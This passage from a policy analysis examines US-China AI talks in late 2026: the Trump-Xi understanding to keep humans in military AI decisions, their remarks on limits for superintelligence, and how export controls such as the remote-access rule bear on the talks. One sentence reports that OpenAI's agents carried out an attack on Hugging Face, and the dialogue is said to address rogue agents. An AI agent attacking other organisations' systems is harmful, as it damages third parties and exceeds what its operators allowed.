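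Trump also spoke of wider limits, telling NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought some restrictions on superintelligence would be good, at least at a minimum level. According to the Hong Kong reporter 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, Trump was asked what the minimum was and said they hadn't discussed definitions. At the White House the next day, he said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Frudd's report, first published in The Epoch Times, adds that the White House didn't answer a request for details before publication.

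The military understanding is the only specific part of these guardrails that any official has described, and it may be all there is to them. The two leaders may also have agreed generally that some regulation would be good and left the rest to their officials. Nothing Trump or Bessent described would have limited the development of AI.

### What moved Washington in November

Bessent's interviewer asked how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while also trying to win the AI race. He answered that these were very different things. The United States, he said, was ahead and had to stay ahead, but the agreement to keep people involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

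This is the most direct evidence available on the motives behind the understanding, and it counts against the idea that fear of Chinese competition produced it. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so he should know. But he had a reason to say this even if it wasn't quite true. Saying that he had bargained because China was catching up would weaken his position in the next round and annoy Republicans in Congress who want tougher controls.

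Military competition almost certainly mattered. An army that expects its enemy to let machines decide within seconds will feel pressure to do the same, even if its generals would prefer to keep people involved. A mutual rule reduces that pressure. Here fear of a rival leads to a limit, but it differs from the fear in the argument about Chinese models because it concerns how fast the other side might fight. It would exist even if American models stayed a year ahead. No American official is reported to have given this as the reason either.

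Fear about AI safety can also encourage racing. Bessent explained the race by saying that AI attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong in general, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The second is more reasonable, because the best models are also useful for finding and repairing flaws. If officials reason this way, a dangerous Chinese model gives them a safety argument for going faster. Fear of accidents and non-state actors led Washington to seek the dialogue, but fear of Chinese models may push it towards racing.

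In his APEC speech, Trump seemed to rule out much more than Bessent had. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Interfax-Ukraine, which gives more of the speech, quotes him as saying that America would not allow it. He also called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

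A few days later he sounded more open to rules. He told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies and costly rules but would accept low-cost ones agreed between two governments. His objection to global regulation conflicts with Beijing's position, since Guo said in September that China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but it would not prevent a deal between Washington and Beijing. If he meant the words "anything to control or stifle", however, his objection would rule out most limits on development.

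Trump seems to judge a limit by how much it would cost American companies. He didn't say that he would accept stricter rules if China got closer. He told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot" just before saying that the two leaders both wanted regulation. At the White House, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", a belief that would make a costly limit very hard to accept.

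Chinese progress probably helped bring about these talks in another way, by making Beijing worth talking to, whether or not Chinese models frighten anyone. In May Bessent spoke of "two AI superpowers" starting to talk, and Trump said in November that no other country was close to either of them. Washington would have little reason to discuss rogue agents or stolen models with a government whose companies couldn't build them. But McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest September results may be near the most the relationship can bear.

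The timing of the Shenzhen understanding also suggests a diplomatic motive. Trump and Xi had met in May and September and expected to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December, and each meeting had to produce some result. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in the midterm elections. An unwritten promise to keep people involved in war is among the easiest AI agreements to reach, because neither side has to give up chips, models or money, and few voters would oppose it.

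### Export controls in the talks

China has complained about American technology controls since the first meeting in Geneva, though its later wording was often milder. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each develop their own strengths rather than guard against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He didn't mention chips in that account, but he very likely meant them. State media were more direct. China Daily's 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

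Four days later BIS issued its rule against remote access. On 17 November Beijing said it opposed the rule and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Trump and Xi met two days later. The Chinese account of the meeting leaves out chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this was no surprise, because Beijing was emphasising the general direction of relations.

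The rule therefore didn't stop the two leaders from meeting or discussing AI. This is only weak evidence against the view that export controls make cooperation on safety impossible, because the Shenzhen understanding required very little of China, and the 90-day grace period meant that few Chinese firms had yet lost any computing power. Beijing might be less willing to accept a deal that required inspections or capped training runs while American rules were holding its companies back.

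The two countries have bargained over export controls before, but only as part of trade deals. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised in the November 2025 agreement to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. In return, Washington suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

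Washington continued to ease its export controls into 2026. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, one contributor counts the licensing of Nvidia's H200 and looser rules on mid-range chips and equipment as American steps towards de-escalation, alongside China's suspension of its controls on rare earths. These American steps, together with the US government's share of H200 revenue and its restraint over blacklisting, show that Washington has been willing to loosen its controls in exchange for minerals, money and calmer relations.

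There is no public sign that Washington has offered to relax a control in exchange for a limit on AI, or that Beijing has offered a limit in exchange for chips. Both governments seem to prefer to discuss the two separately. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere for the AI dialogue. Separate talks make small agreements easier, because a dispute over one chip doesn't have to end the talks about rogue agents, but they make large agreements harder, since the controls are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer.

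The trade talks and the AI dialogue aren't completely separate, because Bessent and He run both and could combine them if their presidents wanted. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen give no hint of that. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and said that remote access "has been curtailed". He treated the new restrictions as a success to keep rather than bargain away.

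He also said that China had ordered few H200s. Offering to sell more would win few concessions from Beijing, which has been turning them away. Remote access would be a better offer, because Chinese developers depend on it and BIS could approve more licences without rewriting its rule.

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 in Miami later in December, the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the grace period under the remote-access rule ends in February.
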